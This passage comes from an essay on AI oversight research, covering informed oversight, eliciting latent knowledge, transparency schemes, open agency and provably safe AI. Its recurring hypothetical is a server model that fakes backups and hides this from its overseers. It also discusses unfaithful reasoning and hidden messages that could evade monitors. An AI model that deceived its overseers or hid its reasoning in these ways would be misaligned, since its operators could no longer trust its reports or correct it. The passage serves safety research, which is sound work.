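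A commenter objected that nobody can work out a system's beliefs from its outputs without assuming something about how irrational it is. This would be a serious problem if the definition relied on M's one true set of beliefs, but Christiano said in answer to another question that he doesn't assume one exists. The overseer has to do better than every reasonable attribution of beliefs to M, and arbitrary attributions are easy to beat because nothing makes them accurate.

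Selection is a harder problem because training searches through many models and may find one that fools the overseer, even when an observer may rightly expect that a typical model won't. Christiano responds by applying the definition to the whole process, including the search.

Hubinger later gave another reason for the overseer to understand the whole training process. Training might turn a search for opportunities to betray the developers into a fixed table of responses stored in M's weights. The finished model would no longer search, so an observer might find no belief about betrayal to attribute to it. An overseer that knew everything the model "believed" could still miss the danger, but one that understood the whole training process would know how the table arose.

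### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Whether an overseer can dominate M depends on how M reasons. Christiano's easiest case is a model that makes short deductions from rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can follow the deductions and see that the rules account for M's successful predictions. It can then conclude that the rules are probably true and use them itself.

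A program might fill a large table with numbers, subject to certain constraints, and read its stock-market forecast from one cell. If the forecasts are good, the other cells probably contain information too, but the rows are unlabelled. The overseer has to search for meanings for the rows that together explain both the constraints and the accuracy of the forecasts. Christiano thinks a sufficiently careful reasoner could probably do this, though he describes his argument as speculative. He worries more about opaque methods that simply work than about models that design other models, because a designer usually has reasons that an overseer could learn.

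He also separated the question of whether an overseer would be universal if its parts were perfectly optimised from whether real training can come close enough to that. He listed practical versions, including debaters trained jointly with the model they discuss, but thought none was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

Hubinger needs the overseer, Amp(M), to outperform M only on questions relevant to oversight, not on tasks like forecasting the stock market. But most of those oversight questions are about M's internal structure, so Amp(M) has to be better than M at answering questions about M itself.

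This may be difficult even if models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found, because Christiano's definition also counts information that guides M's behaviour without appearing in its answers. The server model may be unable to describe when it would fake a backup, yet still contain everything needed to recognise those circumstances when they occur. The overseer has to uncover this information, and copies of M may be no better than M at putting it into words.

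Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Developers could train M to answer questions about its work and reward the answers they can confirm. But M could earn the same reward either by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a human checker would conclude. These two policies give different answers only when the checker would be wrong, for example when the logs look perfect but the backup is missing. Developers most need the right answer in those cases, but they can't reward it because they don't know it.

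### Three routes to transparency

Hubinger lists four kinds of fact that would help an overseer. For the server model, they are:

- What M knows about the network that its reports leave out.
- Which factors affect its decisions most. If M is honest only while it believes that someone reads the logs, the overseer needs to know.
- What M would do in situations that nobody can produce, such as reading the factors of RSA-2048.
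- What M is trying to achieve, if it searches among possible plans.

Developers can learn these facts by inspecting the finished model, by rewarding transparency during training or by choosing a design that is easier to understand. Hubinger expects they will need some combination of all three.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's idea of rewarding transparency by training a model to produce an action together with an explanation. The reward is the overseer's opinion of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This reward discourages transparency when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. Suppose a backup that looks sound earns 10 points and a full explanation earns 5. If M fakes the backup and doesn't explain, it gets 10. If it fakes the backup and explains, it loses the 10 points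 for the backup and gets only 5.

The company could raise the reward for a full explanation to 15, and M would then score higher by confessing. But the company would have to know when an explanation is full. An overseer that can't see what M has left out might award all 15 points to a detailed account of a backup that never happened. Training M to be transparent therefore still requires some independent way to look inside it.

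Carlsmith uses the term "open agency" for building a transparent agent out of opaque parts. He compares it to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but anyone with access to the memos can follow the company's plans, provided the memos reflect what really drives its decisions. The most prominent current version relies on the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act.

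Such reasoning is often unfaithful: it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The parts could also hide messages in innocent-looking text or a shared memory. Carlsmith suggests having another system paraphrase the text, which might destroy a hidden code, and changing the reasoning to check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Developers could also use parts too weak to plot. He is fairly confident that a "corporation" made up of copies of GPT-4 producing readable text would contain no conspirators.

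But a design like this may be slower or more expensive than one that doesn't restrict how the model processes information. Carlsmith expects this disadvantage to become significant eventually, especially if people want the most important reasoning to be readable. The trend may already be unfavourable, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company could still use such a design occasionally, for example to get trustworthy help with inspecting a cheaper model.

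### Separating out the objective

Hubinger sketches two schemes that combine these routes. The first assumes that the most competitive models will be coherent planners. Developers would design M with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its method of searching for plans and its objective. They would inspect each part to check, for example, that no knowledge of the world is stored outside the part meant for it. They would also reward M during training for keeping the division clear.

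The overseer could then read the objective directly. It would only have to check that the other two parts were *value-neutral*, meaning that they don't favour one set of aims over others. A neutral planner would be as good at finding ways to protect the backups as at finding ways to save disk space. Hubinger suggests testing for neutrality with existing measures of how much an action helps some aims at the expense of others.

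Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that future models would divide this way. He expected that many forms of intelligent reasoning wouldn't separate easily into a world model, a search and an objective. He thought the division was useful for studying the problem but worried about treating it as a plan. Another participant replied that the division was a minor part of the post, and Shah withdrew his comment from the newsletter because he couldn't explain clearly what seemed wrong.

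The doubt is still reasonable. Even *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, which places most of the difficulty in pointing powerful reasoning at any target, does not assume that a practical AI system will have a single clean "goal slot". Hubinger's scheme can answer this only by building the division into M's design. Developers then have to accept worse performance if a less orderly model would do better, and inspectors still have to confirm that M has not developed a second objective elsewhere.

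### Training a model only to predict

Hubinger's second scheme removes the objective. Developers would train M only to predict, and would inspect it to confirm that it contains a model of the world but no search for plans. People would examine M's knowledge with transparency tools and make the decisions themselves. At the server company, an engineer might learn from M that a disk is about to fail and then decide what to do about it. Hubinger's main concern is whether people working this way could keep up with a model that acts on its own.

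A commenter under his post raised the more basic problem that accurate prediction may require the kind of search the inspection is meant to exclude. Suppose M has to predict Apple's share price on the day the company reveals a new phone. The price depends on whether Apple's engineers have solved some technical problem, and a strong enough predictor might find out by searching for a solution itself.

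Another commenter replied, with medium confidence, that a predictor could use search and still, like GPT-3, be passive towards the world compared with a system that pursues a goal. Such a predictor would probably be safe if its search served only the prediction. But the overseer could then no longer approve M just by checking that it did no search. The overseer would have to work out what the search was for, which is the same problem as reading an objective in the first scheme.

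Even partial success could be useful if it let developers extract M's beliefs about how training differs from deployment, because they could then use M only where it cannot tell the two apart. The counting formula for clean trials would then be more likely to apply. Hubinger also thinks the world model may be among the easiest parts of M to find, because developers can look for the parts that carry the most information about the world.

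### How far inspection has come

Inspection has produced useful clues, but nothing close to the evidence that condition 4 requires. Probes have recovered information that models left out of their answers, but the best tool in AuditBench did not use the model's internals.

AuditBench also tested only whether an agent could find something that researchers had put in a model. To approve M, the overseer has to show that M contains nothing dangerous, which requires a much more complete understanding. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that many methods for detecting broad features of a model's thinking were poorly suited to providing that understanding. Methods that trace a network's mechanisms are meant to provide it eventually, but he judged them very far from doing so.

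He distinguishes this practical difficulty from a possible limit in principle. A model much more capable than people may use concepts that people cannot learn. Some of what a network computes may also have no explanation much shorter than the network. In that case, a person could have access to every weight and still not understand M well enough to approve it.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to speed up this research greatly, because experiments can often show whether an explanation of a network is right. Many copies of an AI system could trace mechanisms in parallel, at a scale human researchers could not match. That could overcome the practical difficulty, but the company would need some reason to trust the copies' reports. If there is a limit in principle, Amp(M) might understand M when no person does, and people would have to rely on the overseer's report.

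### Proving that an output is safe

A mathematical proof might provide near-certainty without anyone having to understand M. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes surrounding an AI system with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

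The verifier can check M's outputs instead of M itself. Suppose M writes a backup script, and the verifier proves that no run of the script can delete the last copy of a database. As far as that danger is concerned, the company can then use the script even if M is opaque or malign. This would make condition 4 much easier to meet, because the company would need only a model whose outputs are useful and provably safe.

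Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change to one in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, although an AI system, unlike a bridge, may search for gaps in its designers' assumptions.

A proof is only as reliable as the world model it relies on. If the world model has a probability of at most w of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1−w)^n. If w is one in a million, the chance of failure over 10,000 steps could be up to 1%. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the company would need w to be about one in ten billion, the same limit that M had to meet for each input. The company would then have to be nearly certain about its description of disks,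 networks and people instead of about M.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, causal models that experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proven to agree with the laws of physics are at level 4. The researchers accept that physics-based rigour won't be available for social behaviour, and suggest letting the world model allow a range of possible human actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict people, but the requirement can be too strict. For example, if operators might type any command, no script can guarantee that a database survives unless it takes away their power to delete it.

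One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the guarantee would be strong enough to use.

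They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing as a practical answer, because the accurate model may exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can read. Developers would first have to solve the problem of eliciting the system's latent knowledge. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the system might choose, whereas an attacking system needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan.

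The specification is a further obstacle. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting anything, and they could write one for "never delete the last copy". Honest reporting is much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications from 0 to 7, and a natural-language rule interpreted by an opaque AI system reaches only level 2. Christiano's plan to use a trusted model of the overseer as the specification would improve on this only to the extent that people could verify that model.

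Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in automated theorem proving to make verification easier, though proofs are often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs. Even with better provers, someone would still have to decide what to prove. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but to verify that, the overseer would again have to know what M believes.
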